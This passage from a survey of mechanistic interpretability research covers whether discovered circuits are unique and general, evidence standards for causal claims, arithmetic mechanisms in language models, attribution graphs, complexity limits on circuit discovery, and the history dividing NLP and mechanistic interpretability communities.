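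The guarantee covers how changing the dataset affects one search program, but does not show that the mechanism is unique. A program that always tested the bit-copying network's first neuron before the second would always delete the first and keep the second, so its circuit would be stable even though the first neuron works just as well. A program that chose between them at random would leave both undecided, so the certified circuit would contain neither. Something similar happened in Pythia-1.4B, where keeping only the connections found in all five conditions lost most of the performance.

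### Three kinds of evidence about refusal

Some of the confusion comes from the wording of claims. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims using Judea Pearl's hierarchy of questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. Their example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests.

| Evidence | Question about refusal | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
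|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer predict refusal? | Someone can read refusal off this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them has this effect on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, or works against new attacks |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, which tricked the model into complying, what change would have made it refuse? | That change would have produced a refusal in this run | Whether it would do so on other prompts |

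The activations might predict refusal because an earlier layer detects some other concept, such as violent language, and affects both the activations and the answer. Intervening on the later layer can rule out this explanation. But even if the intervention changes the refusal rate, other parts of the model may also be able to change it, and the model may still refuse without the part that was tested. A researcher needs the counterfactual to say that a component was necessary on a given prompt, and must also rule out the alternatives before calling it *the* mechanism. Ruling them out is a separate task at every level of the hierarchy.

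Researchers can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, but it is hard to decide what else to hold fixed. If backup heads can respond to the change, the model may still refuse. If the experimenter freezes them, it may not. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. One open problem that Joshi and colleagues list is determining when activation patching answers the counterfactual question a researcher means to ask.

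They also compared wording with evidence in 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This result depends on how they classified verbs. For example, they treat "encodes" as a word that can imply a counterfactual claim, but many researchers use it to mean only that a probe succeeded.

### The disclosure audit

Lin and Liu (May 2026) propose a remedy in another position paper, *Position*. They argue that any paper making a causal claim about a network should list the assumptions the claim needs, test at least one, and say how the conclusions would change if that assumption failed. For activation patching, the assumptions would include that the circuit contains all the relevant pathways and that the patch does not activate a normally dormant pathway. They borrow the practice from econometrics, where authors state such assumptions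 so that others can dispute them.

Their slogan is "validation is not identification". A validation score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, measures what happened in an experiment. An identification assumption is a reason to think that only one mechanism could have produced that result. The bit-copying network shows the difference, because two circuits that share no neurons both get perfect scores.

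Lin and Liu audited ten papers to find out how common the substitution is. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. In their judgement, none included a test that could have refuted its assumptions, although three included a partial one. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the two, and three more did so in part. The two that did distinguish them were written to criticise existing methods.

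An extension to 30 papers again found no dedicated sections. It found the substitution in 19 papers under a strict rule for settling disagreements between coders, and in 26 under a permissive rule.

The authors acknowledge most of the weaknesses. They chose the first ten papers deliberately, so the counts don't measure how common the problem is in the field, and only one person coded those papers. Two people coded the 30, but their agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was low, at 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a second coder later recoded the same papers, agreement with the settled labels on that question was only 0.08.

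The coders of the 30 papers also read only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue. An abstract cannot contain a section on assumptions, so the finding that none of these papers had one means very little. The result for the first ten papers is sounder because the coder searched the main text, but some labels are debatable. For example, the audit records no test of assumptions in Wang and colleagues' paper, although they tested whether their circuit was complete and reported that it sometimes failed the test. The recommendation does not depend on the counts, because a reader can judge a claim about "the circuit" more easily if its authors say why they believe there is only one.

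### Accepting several answers or choosing one

Some researchers may not mind that several explanations pass the same tests. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues allow that someone who wants only to predict or control a network could likewise accept several explanations. Joshi and colleagues add that how much one needs to know depends on the task. Steering a model may require knowing only the subspace that contains a group of related concepts, while editing one fact requires separating the individual concepts.

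How satisfying a class of mechanisms is as an explanation depends on what its members have in common. The copying circuits in Pythia share heads that carry out a known two-step procedure, so a researcher can explain the behaviour without choosing among them. In the XOR network, the two algorithms that passed agree on the output but reach it differently, so the result doesn't show which one the network uses.

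This position also favours reporting the whole class rather than one member. An engineer who wants to stop the bit-copying network from copying has to remove both neurons, so a repair based on a paper that presented the first neuron as the circuit would fail. Joshi and colleagues also object that explanations that match on the tested prompts may differ on others, and that nobody can tell which will remain correct without knowing what distinguishes them.

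Researchers could instead add criteria until one explanation is left. Sparsity is the obvious candidate, but Méloux and colleagues found that it did not single out one explanation in their networks. They also doubt that researchers should dismiss a quite different explanation because it has one more node. Sparsity can even favour the wrong explanation. In the bit-copying network, it favours either neuron alone over the pair, although both neurons carry the bit in every ordinary run.

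A better criterion than sparsity is to require a causal justification for whatever a circuit leaves out. Wang and colleagues' completeness test does this by removing the same parts from the circuit and the full network and comparing the effects. Suppose the circuit is the first neuron alone. Removing that neuron destroys the circuit but leaves the full network's output unchanged, so the circuit fails the test. The circuit with both neurons passes. The test distinguishes the right circuit because it adds evidence about the network, whereas sparsity only adds a preference among circuits that fit equally well.

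It is also much harder to satisfy, and the circuit for indirect object identification only partly met it. Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that, for a proposed algorithm, further interventions may not help at all unless researchers also restrict how they match its variables to the network. For circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend a more modest routine of extracting each one at least three times, keeping the connections that appear in most of the runs, and testing the result on the other conditions before concluding that two circuits are separate mechanisms.

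## From circuits to general explanations

Repeated extraction shows whether a search keeps finding the same circuit on one kind of prompt. It leaves open how far the resulting explanation holds. Researchers mean at least four things when they call an explanation general:

- across inputs: the circuit also explains other prompts for the same task
- across tasks: the same parts do similar work in other tasks
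- across models: other networks solve the task in the same way
- across scale and training: the explanation still holds when the model is larger or has trained for longer

An explanation that is general in one way may not be general in another. For example, ten models could all identify indirect objects in the same way but use that method for no other task.

### The indirect object circuit on other prompts

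A circuit's score is usually an average, which can hide prompts on which the circuit fails badly. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tests three published circuits for such prompts. Two come from GPT-2 small: Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification, and a circuit for "greater than" comparisons, which completes a range of years with a later year. The third comes from a four-layer transformer without MLPs and predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation.

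They replaced every signal from outside the circuit with the corresponding signal from a corrupted prompt. Combining 1,000 prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones gave a million pairs for each circuit. They then compared the circuit's output with the full model's over the whole vocabulary, using the KL divergence:

D = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the probability that the full model gives to token t, and q(t) is the probability that the circuit gives to it. D is zero when p and q are identical.

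| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Even the averages are high. A divergence of 5.15 means that the circuit typically gives the tokens the model favours about 170 times less probability than the model does. The divergence is high partly because the test was severe, since the corrupted prompts could differ in the place and the object as well as the names, whereas the original dataset changed only the names.

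The worst prompts for the indirect object circuit were ordinary. Many involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspect that some parts outside the circuit respond only in romantic contexts. Their dataset contained just eight objects, so other objects might give equally bad results. In the documentation task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted prompt with a parameter called "file", which the circuit then wrongly predicted. This shows that connections outside the circuit can carry a parameter name to the output. Because the name came from the corrupted prompt, it is weaker evidence of what those connections do in an ordinary run. The "greater than" circuit did better, and its most probable answer matched the model's even in its ten worst pairs.

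The algorithm usually attributed to the indirect object circuit discards any name that occurs twice, so it has no answer if both names do. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (November 2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore added one or two sentences to the prompts to mention the correct name again.

| Mentions of the right name | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as share of model |
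|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

When both names appeared twice in the prompt, GPT-2 small still made the right name about eight times as probable as the wrong one. The circuit did better than the full model, which counts against it as an explanation of the model. Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way they ran it. Only "John" occurs twice in the original prompts, so the circuit has no connection that could carry information about a second "Mary", and the test ablates everything outside the circuit. The isolated circuit therefore detects only the repetition of "John", which is enough to identify "Mary" as the answer. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the two repeated names.

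The team searched for new circuits on the altered prompts and found all the original heads again, with extra connections from the added words. The connections overlapped by 92% for two mentions and 85% for three. The team considers this surprisingly good generalisation, which is true of the heads but less true of the algorithm, because it produces no answer on prompts where the model has a clear preference. The same components can therefore reappear on new prompts even when the description of what they do has to change.

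### Families of prompts

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a separate circuit for every prompt instead of one for a whole dataset. They start from the way an attention head scores a pair of tokens:

score = xᵀΩy

The vectors x and y are the residual stream at the receiving and source positions, and Ω is a matrix built from the head's weights. A standard decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions, with one direction in each pair for the receiving position and one for the source. The program measures what every earlier component contributes along each direction. It removes the most influential contributions one at a time until the head's attention to the source falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the head to attend there, and the program repeats the procedure for the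 heads that produced them. This takes a single run of the model and no corrupted prompts.

The circuits for indirect object identification fell into families. In GPT-2 small, the families depended on whether the right name came first or second, and varying the wording in fifteen ways made no clear difference. Pythia-160M had more and smaller families, which depended on the wording. One name mover head in GPT-2 small received roughly opposite signals in the model's two families. When the right name came second, four heads marked it with a signal that an automatic labelling program described as the second item in a parallel pair. When it came first, the name mover head relied on more general cues about sentence structure.

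Franco and colleagues conclude that the two families use different mechanisms upstream of the same head. But a single mechanism could also produce opposite signals if it carried a variable with two values, "first" and "second". Earlier results support this possibility. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads mostly pass on the position of the repeated name, and Makelov and colleagues flipped most answers by patching one direction for the order of the names. The families are also distinguished by their structure, but Bayat Makou and colleagues showed that circuits with different connections can do the same job. Running each family's signals on the other family's prompts would better test whether the mechanisms differ.

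The labels are tentative too. A language model wrote them, and they passed a statistical check for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31% of those in Gemma 2 2B.

The same team translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese for a multilingual model. The prompts grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. The languages shared components, but counting shared heads would have missed differences between their circuits. The signals between components were often specific to one language, and the circuits differed more between less closely related languages, although four languages give only six pairs to compare.

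### Formal tests of six circuits

The studies of altered prompts assume that a circuit works on its original ones. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, checked this for six published circuits. Two came from small transformers whose weights a program had compiled from written instructions, so the right answer was known. The others were the three circuits in the adversarial evaluation and an induction circuit from a small transformer. Three of their tests are strict:

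- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better on about half of the prompts, within ten percentage points.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the rest of the model's score should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit.

The equivalence test checks whether a circuit is sufficient, and the independence test checks whether it is necessary. The team also compared each circuit with random ones, which is an easier test to pass.

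| Test | Compiled circuits | Induction | Indirect object | Greater than | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| More faithful than random circuits with this share of the model's connections | – | 30% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Does more damage when removed than connections outside it | – | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
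| Does more damage when removed than a random circuit of its size | – | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

None of the four circuits that researchers had found in trained models passed every strict test, and the two from GPT-2 small passed none. They are still far from arbitrary, since the indirect object circuit reproduced the model's behavior better than random circuits that kept 90% of the model's connections.

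A circuit can fail the equivalence test over a tiny difference because the test counts how often the circuit does worse, not by how much. A circuit that was always worse by a thousandth of a logit would fail. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also limited evidence, because a circuit passes when the test detects no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss one.

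The minimality results are easier to interpret. Removing about half of the connections in the "greater than" circuit, or about a fifth of those in the indirect object circuit, had little effect on how well the circuit matched the model. Extra connections make a circuit more robust but less informative, which explains how the "greater than" circuit could do best in the adversarial evaluation and still fail the minimality test.

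### Heads shared between tasks

If every task had its own circuit, a complete set of circuits might be no easier to understand than the model. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for shared parts in GPT-2 medium, a larger model than Wang and colleagues used, by comparing indirect object identification with a task about coloured objects. In the second task, the prompt lists, for example, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the pencil's colour.

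The two tasks shared 25 (78%) of the 32 most important heads. In both, some heads detect a repeated word and late heads copy an answer from earlier in the prompt. Between these steps, heads in the indirect object circuit steer the late heads away from one name, while heads in the colour circuit steer them towards the object the question is about. To test this role in the colour circuit, the team blocked three heads from attending to the question. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, close to guessing among three colours. When the team blocked randomly chosen heads instead, accuracy was 49.9%.

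GPT-2 medium is poor at the colour task, and the comparison with the indirect object task suggested why. The heads that suppress wrong names in the indirect object task were also active here, but they spread their signal over all the colours, including the right one. When the researchers adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the indirect object circuit, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Later heads also changed as expected from that circuit. The researchers supplied the missing signal themselves, so the gain doesn't show that the model could have produced it. The result is still good evidence that the late heads respond to the signal in the same way in both tasks, which an overlap in heads alone could not establish.

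Both tasks involve choosing one of a few words in the prompt and copying it, so some sharing is unsurprising. The "greater than" circuit in GPT-2 small shares essentially no heads or specific behaviours with the indirect object circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues review later studies, from 2024 and 2025, that also found shared components mainly between related tasks.

### Arithmetic with many rules or one

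Reuse helps most when a model has a short procedure to reuse. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (October 2024) argued that language models have no such procedure for arithmetic. They studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on problems such as 226 − 68. About 200 neurons in each of the later MLP layers were enough to get the right answers, and many of these neurons followed narrow rules. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of numbers in that range.

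An invented set of rules shows how such neurons could produce an exact answer:

| Rule for the result | Numbers that satisfy every rule so far |
|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 31 numbers |
| Even | 16 numbers |
| Leaves 3 when divided by 5 | 158, 168, 178 |
| Between 140 and 160 | 158 |

Each rule raises the logits of many numbers, but 158 is the only number that all four raise. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the important neurons to a type of rule. Ablating all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that type applied to. Accuracy on other problems fell less.

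They also tracked Pythia-6.9B through training. The rules accumulated gradually, and the neurons that implemented them in the finished model already accounted for most of the rules' combined effect at earlier stages. They found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier algorithm.

This is a problem for anyone who wants a compact explanation. Column addition is easy to state and predicts a correct answer every time, but these models made mistakes. To predict those mistakes, a researcher would need to know how strongly thousands of neurons promote each answer. More rules applied to problems the model got wrong than to problems it got right, but together they supported the right answer slightly less. The general explanation might then be a long list that can't be shortened.

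Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion from largely the same models. They found that a number's representation combines a straight line with points on several circles. On a circle with period 10, for example, 37 and 47 share a point because both end in 7. The model can add two numbers by adding their angles:

cos(2π(a + b)/T) = cos(2πa/T) cos(2πb/T) − sin(2πa/T) sin(2πb/T)

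T is the period of the circle. For 37 + 45 with T = 10, the positions on the circle are 7 and 5. They add to 12, which is the same point as 2, the last digit of 82. Circles with other periods narrow down the rest of the answer. In GPT-J, attention heads in the middle layers bring both numbers to the last token, one group of MLPs combines them, and later MLPs convert the result into logits.

To test the proposed shape, they patched in a reconstruction of the first number that used only the line and the circles. At the best layer, the reconstruction raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the complete activation and 3.09 for a curve with the same number of terms. The reconstruction worked less well for multiplication, division without remainders and solving a simple equation, and on these tasks a general-purpose summary of the activations did better. Nikankin and colleagues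 studied all four arithmetic operations, so part of the disagreement is about scope.

The two accounts may also describe the same computation, one in terms of neurons and the other in terms of circles. A neuron that activates for numbers with a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 could be responding to a point on the circle with period 5. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such circles are involved but consider them an incomplete explanation. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that rules of thumb and exact computation may coexist in one model.

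In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (May 2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B reuses its addition mechanism for months. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Although it represents the twelve months in a circle, it instead adds on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal addition. It uses the same mechanism for days of the week and hours. This is more impressive than the overlap in heads, because the team identified what the shared part computes.

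*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) treats the result as a reason to trust the model on new kinds of addition, as long as the model keeps using this circuit and the circuit keeps controlling the answer. A researcher who knows how the circuit adds therefore still has to find out which questions activate it.

### The same task in other models

Merullo and colleagues repeated the indirect object study in GPT-2 medium and found every type of head that Wang and colleagues had described, but the negative name movers behaved differently. In GPT-2 small, these heads attend to all the names and seem to make the prediction less confident. In GPT-2 medium, a single negative name mover attends only to the repeated name and lowers its score. This head was the most important one in their patching experiments.

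*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to Pythia models of many sizes at many points in training. For each of three stages of the indirect object circuit, the team measured how much of the effect came from heads of a known type, such as name movers or induction heads. The same algorithm appeared in models of different sizes after similar amounts of training text. It persisted even when some heads stopped doing a job during training and others took it over. Larger models tended to have larger circuits.

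This is the best evidence that a finding from a small language model can apply to a bigger one, but it covers only models with at most a few billion weights. It also depends on describing the circuits coarsely. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M can both use name movers, but Franco and colleagues found that they differ in whether their circuits change with name order or with wording.

Even very similar networks can learn different procedures. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied small networks trained on modular addition, in which counting starts again from zero at a fixed number, as hours do. Earlier work had found a "clock" algorithm in such networks. To add 8 and 6 on a twelve-hour clock, this algorithm turns them into angles of 240° and 180° and adds these to get 420°, the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock.

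Some networks used a "pizza" algorithm instead, which takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. Here the midpoint lies in the direction of 210°, and doubling that angle gives 420° again. This method fails when the points are opposite each other, as 8 and 2 are, because the midpoint is then the centre of the circle and has no direction. Networks can compensate by using several circles. The algorithm a network learned depended on its width and how strongly it used attention, and switched abruptly as these varied. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm at once.

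A reply, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), argues that both kinds of network carry out one more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By the exact theorem, a number on a twelve-hour clock is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. If both remainders are 2, the number must be 2. The networks in the study worked with a circle of 59 numbers, which cannot be divided evenly because 59 is prime. In both clock and pizza networks, groups of neurons approximated the division by responding at regular intervals, such as about every four numbers, and the overlap between groups picked out the answer.

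Whether the networks use the same mechanism therefore depends on the level of description. The abstract account covers more networks but predicts less about each one. Someone who knows only that a network combines approximate remainders could not predict that a pizza network has trouble on one of its circles when the two numbers are opposite each other.

### Attribution graphs

Most circuits in this literature describe how a model performs a task, whereas an attribution graph describes how it produced one answer to one prompt. Anthropic researchers introduced these graphs in 2025 in papers including *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues). They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a network whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the outputs of the MLPs in that layer and later ones. They then substitute the transcoder for the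 original MLPs to get a replacement model, whose features are easier to interpret than neurons.

For a particular prompt, they then hold the attention weights and the layer normalisation at the values they had in the original model's run. They also add error nodes, which restore whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. With these values fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is a simple product:

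effect = activation of the sending feature × weight of the connection

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a feature promoting "Austin" in an attribution graph receives 2.0 units of input from a feature for Texas, 1.5 from one for state capitals and 0.5 from error nodes. The graph then explains 3.5 of the 4.0 units and leaves an eighth of the input unexplained. In the published example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the graph showed it getting from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with ones for California changed the answer to Sacramento, so the intermediate step did affect the answer.

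The graphs leave out a lot. Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph can show what a head carried from "Dallas" but not why it attended there. Researchers also remove many small effects when they prune the graph to make it readable. Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a companion study of a smaller model, the best replacement model, run without error nodes, chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. Researchers therefore need to test each graph with its own interventions on the original model.

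Franco and colleagues' method fills part of the gap in explaining attention and needs no replacement model. They traced a similar prompt about Dallas through Gemma 2 2B. An MLP in layer 17 sent a signal that made a head in the next layer look for geographic associations, and the head then moved "Austin" to the end of the prompt. But their method does not trace what caused the MLP to send its signal, which transcoders do well. Combining the two methods would trace more of the path.

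A general explanation would have to combine many such graphs. Every prompt uses the same transcoder, so the graphs draw on the same set of features, and researchers can check whether the Texas feature plays the same role in other prompts. The connections are harder to combine because they depend on where the attention heads attended in each run. Researchers could instead use the transcoder's weights, which don't change with the prompt, but these include many connections between features that are never active together.

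Franco and colleagues take a step towards general explanations by sorting prompts into families. They group prompts whose circuits share many connections and choose a typical circuit to represent each family. To predict anything about a new prompt, a researcher would also need a rule that assigns it to a family before tracing its circuit. Such a rule would turn a collection of individual explanations into a general one. Barez and colleagues list generalisability among the field's open problems.

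### When a causal finding carries over

In causal inference, the theory of transportability describes when an experimental result from one setting holds in another. Joshi and colleagues recommend using it in interpretability. They attribute many failures of model editing, such as edits that stop working when someone rewords the question, to unexamined assumptions that results will carry over to new settings.

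Suppose that a researcher ablates one S-inhibition head on a set of prompts in which half have the right name first (the figures are invented). The ablation lowers the logit difference by 3.0 on those prompts and by 1.0 on the rest, an average of 2.0. Now suppose that the right name comes first in only 10% of the text that users write. The general rule is:

effect in the new setting = Σ (effect in group z) × (share of group z in the new setting)

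Here the weighted average is 3.0 × 0.1 + 1.0 × 0.9 = 1.2. Using the original average of 2.0 would overstate the head's importance by two thirds.

The calculation is valid if the ablation has the same effect within each group in both settings and the experiment included every group that occurs in the new setting. The first condition fails if romantic objects also change the effect and are more common in users' text, unless the researcher makes them a separate group. The second condition fails for prompts that repeat both names, because the experiment didn't include any. Reweighting the original results therefore could not have revealed the extra connections that Nainani and colleagues found.

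Applying a result to another model is riskier still, since the mechanism may differ. Tigges and colleagues' results give some reason to expect similar heads in a larger Pythia model, but researchers would have to measure the size of an effect again. They can often avoid the problem by repeating the experiment in the new setting, which is much easier with a language model than with patients. They need transportability when they cannot sample that setting in advance, as with the questions people will ask a model next year.

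### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that many natural versions of circuit discovery are intractable, even for simple multilayer perceptrons. For example, finding the smallest circuit that gives the same output as the full network on a single input is NP-hard, so no efficient program can solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Requiring the circuit to match the network on every input makes the problem harder still, because even checking one candidate can mean searching a huge number of possible inputs, about 10³⁰ for a network with 100 binary input units.

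Restricting properties of the network or the circuit often leaves these problems hard, and for some of them no efficient program can guarantee even an approximate answer.

These results concern the worst case. The networks people train may be easier, since training may give them a more convenient structure. Checking whether a logical formula can be true is also NP-hard, yet programs routinely do it for industrial problems with enormous numbers of variables. The theorem rules out a fast search that is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in every network, but people can still find useful circuits that aren't the smallest. If a greedy program returns a circuit with 200 connections, 150 might have been enough.

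Adolfi and colleagues also identify more modest, achievable goals. One is to find a working circuit with at least one component that it needs to work. Suppose that the full network has 1,024 components and gives the right output, and that it fails when all of them are ablated. A researcher can put the components in any order and ablate the first half. If the output is still right, the point at which the network fails lies in the second half, and otherwise it lies in the first. Halving the range ten times finds a component whose removal changes the output from right to wrong. The method is fast because it has to find only one such component, and the circuit it returns may still contain hundreds of components that do nothing.

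## The missed-opportunities argument

Complexity theory is only one of the older fields that bear on mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), causal inference, statistics and philosophy also had relevant methods, or had already made similar mistakes. Some critics think that mechanistic interpretability lost time by neglecting them. Their case runs as follows:

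1. NLP interpretability, causal inference and philosophy already had methods the field needed and warnings about errors it went on to make.
2. The mechanistic interpretability community largely did not use them.
3. If it had, it would have produced better knowledge sooner.
4. The separation therefore cost the field something, and closer contact would help.

The missed-opportunities argument combines claims that several people have made separately, though no author appears to use that name. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that NLP researchers already had many of the relevant methods and that the newer mechanistic interpretability community overlooked them. They add that the division between the two groups duplicates work and limits shared knowledge, and they want the groups to connect. Mueller and colleagues trace the field's causal methods to Lewis and Pearl, and its current problems to the 1980s.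 Williams and colleagues, who write about philosophy, come closest to the label with their phrase "significant unrealised potential". The argument's conclusion depends on the claim that researchers would have learned things sooner, but none of these authors measures how much sooner, and the claim has to be tested on particular cases.

### How two communities came to study language models

People were reverse-engineering neural networks long before the field had a name. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published backpropagation, the algorithm used to train most neural networks, and examined the weights and activations of a small trained network to see whether it had learned the rules a person would use. Mueller and colleagues call this arguably the first mechanistic interpretability study. Later researchers extracted rules or decision trees from networks, until the networks became so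 large that nobody could make sense of the results. Barez and colleagues compare today's work on circuits to 1990s work that turned recurrent networks into finite state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed number of states.

NLP interpretability took shape around 2016 with studies of how recurrent networks handle grammar. The field's BlackboxNLP workshop began in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which gave interpretability its own track in 2020. Some of this work was already causal. In 2018, for example, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to work out how to change a network's activations, then changed them.

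The term "mechanistic interpretability" came from computer vision. Chris Olah first used it publicly in March 2020, in a series of articles about circuits by researchers at OpenAI. Interpretability in vision then mostly meant saliency maps, which were drawing more and more criticism, and Olah has confirmed that he wanted a name to set circuits apart from them. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the approach was new and important in vision. Vision also dominated machine learning at the time. At one of the main machine learning conferences in 2020, more than three times as many papers cited the leading vision conference as cited any ACL conference.

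Some of the researchers then moved to Anthropic, which began publishing a similar series on transformers in December 2021. Their goals and methods for studying language models continued what NLP researchers were already doing, but the two groups hardly knew each other. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the resulting confusion a historical accident.

The newcomers differed from NLP researchers more in culture than in method. Many came from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning, because they feared that language models could threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed academic publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous research. Popular tutorials often began their reading lists with work from 2021 or 2022, so beginners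 could easily miss earlier work. In his widely read 2022 guide, Neel Nanda wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste, but he did not define it strictly.

In 2023, as the newer community began to publish at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that its work overlooked or repeated earlier research. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, welcomed a paper on controlling models through their internal representations but objected that it ignored about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Others wrote that particular findings were not new, and one joked that it was the time of year when people reinvent probing. These posts show that NLP researchers were frustrated, but they come from one side of the dispute and do not establish how common the problem was.

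Many of the same researchers soon adopted the label. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to money and recruitment. Charities linked to effective altruism had granted millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability. In 2024 a professor at Cornell Tech asked people planning to start a PhD which area excited them most, and they overwhelmingly named mechanistic interpretability. Using the term also showed that a researcher was following the newer community's work. The term therefore came to cover the whole field, even though the two groups still attended different meetings and read different papers.

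### Old problems under new names

People in AI safety made the same complaint. In Räuker and colleagues' survey of interpretability, *Toward Transparent AI*, only one of 21 subsections was about circuits, and only four drew heavily on work from the safety community. A coauthor argued in 2023 that this community had renamed or reinvented several existing lines of research, and that its members often advised beginners to start projects instead of reading much of the literature.

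The best example is superposition. In 2012 Bengio and colleagues described "entangled" representations, in which individual neurons mix several underlying factors, and a large literature on disentangling them followed. In 2016 Arora and colleagues used "superposition" to describe how an ambiguous word's vector combines its meanings. Olah and colleagues wrote about superposition and "polysemantic" neurons in 2020 and mentioned the work on entanglement only briefly. A student searching for one set of terms could miss years of papers that used the other.

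The charge of reinvention is less convincing for circuits. The critic compared explaining a network with program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to meet a specification, since both involve finding a program that does what is required. Program synthesis is known to fail on large problems, which suggests that circuit analysis will not scale either. Commenters replied that this was possible but far from obvious, and that "reinvention" was much too strong a word for the research. One pointed out that work on toy problems in other sciences has often led to theories that solve real ones. Another thought that reinventing and reframing ideas was valuable in itself. Others welcomed the criticism and offered another example of reinvention. They said that causal scrubbing, the community's method for testing hypotheses about circuits, closely resembled earlier work on causal abstraction.

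Even where two fields share a problem, the older one may not have a solution. Most of the papers on entanglement studied autoencoders, so it is hard to say how much they would have helped someone trying to find thousands of concepts in a language model.

### Activation patching

Nanda's guide credited activation patching to Meng and colleagues' 2022 paper on editing facts. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Vig's and Geiger's groups had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. The guide also described patching as mechanistic but the 2022 paper as non-mechanistic, although that paper used patching to decide where to edit.

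Credit was clearly misplaced in this case, but it is a poor example of lost time. Belinkov co-wrote both Vig and colleagues' paper and the one from 2022, so the later team did not have to rediscover the method. Within months, Wang and colleagues were using a version of it to trace the circuit for indirect object identification.

Any harm came from learning the technique without the theory behind it. Statisticians had been defining direct and indirect effects since at least 1992, and Pearl's version dates from 2001. A reader who started with the 2022 paper might well treat the result of a patch as a measure of the component's importance, and be surprised when noising and denoising give different results.

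### Philosophers on backups, beliefs and introspection

Philosophers discussed redundant causes for decades before anyone found backup heads in GPT-2 small. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on statistical errors in the field, treats the Hydra effect, in which later layers make up for an ablated one, as what philosophers call overdetermination. But Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in 2022 just by ablating some heads and examining the model again. Mueller connected such findings to the philosophical literature in 2024.

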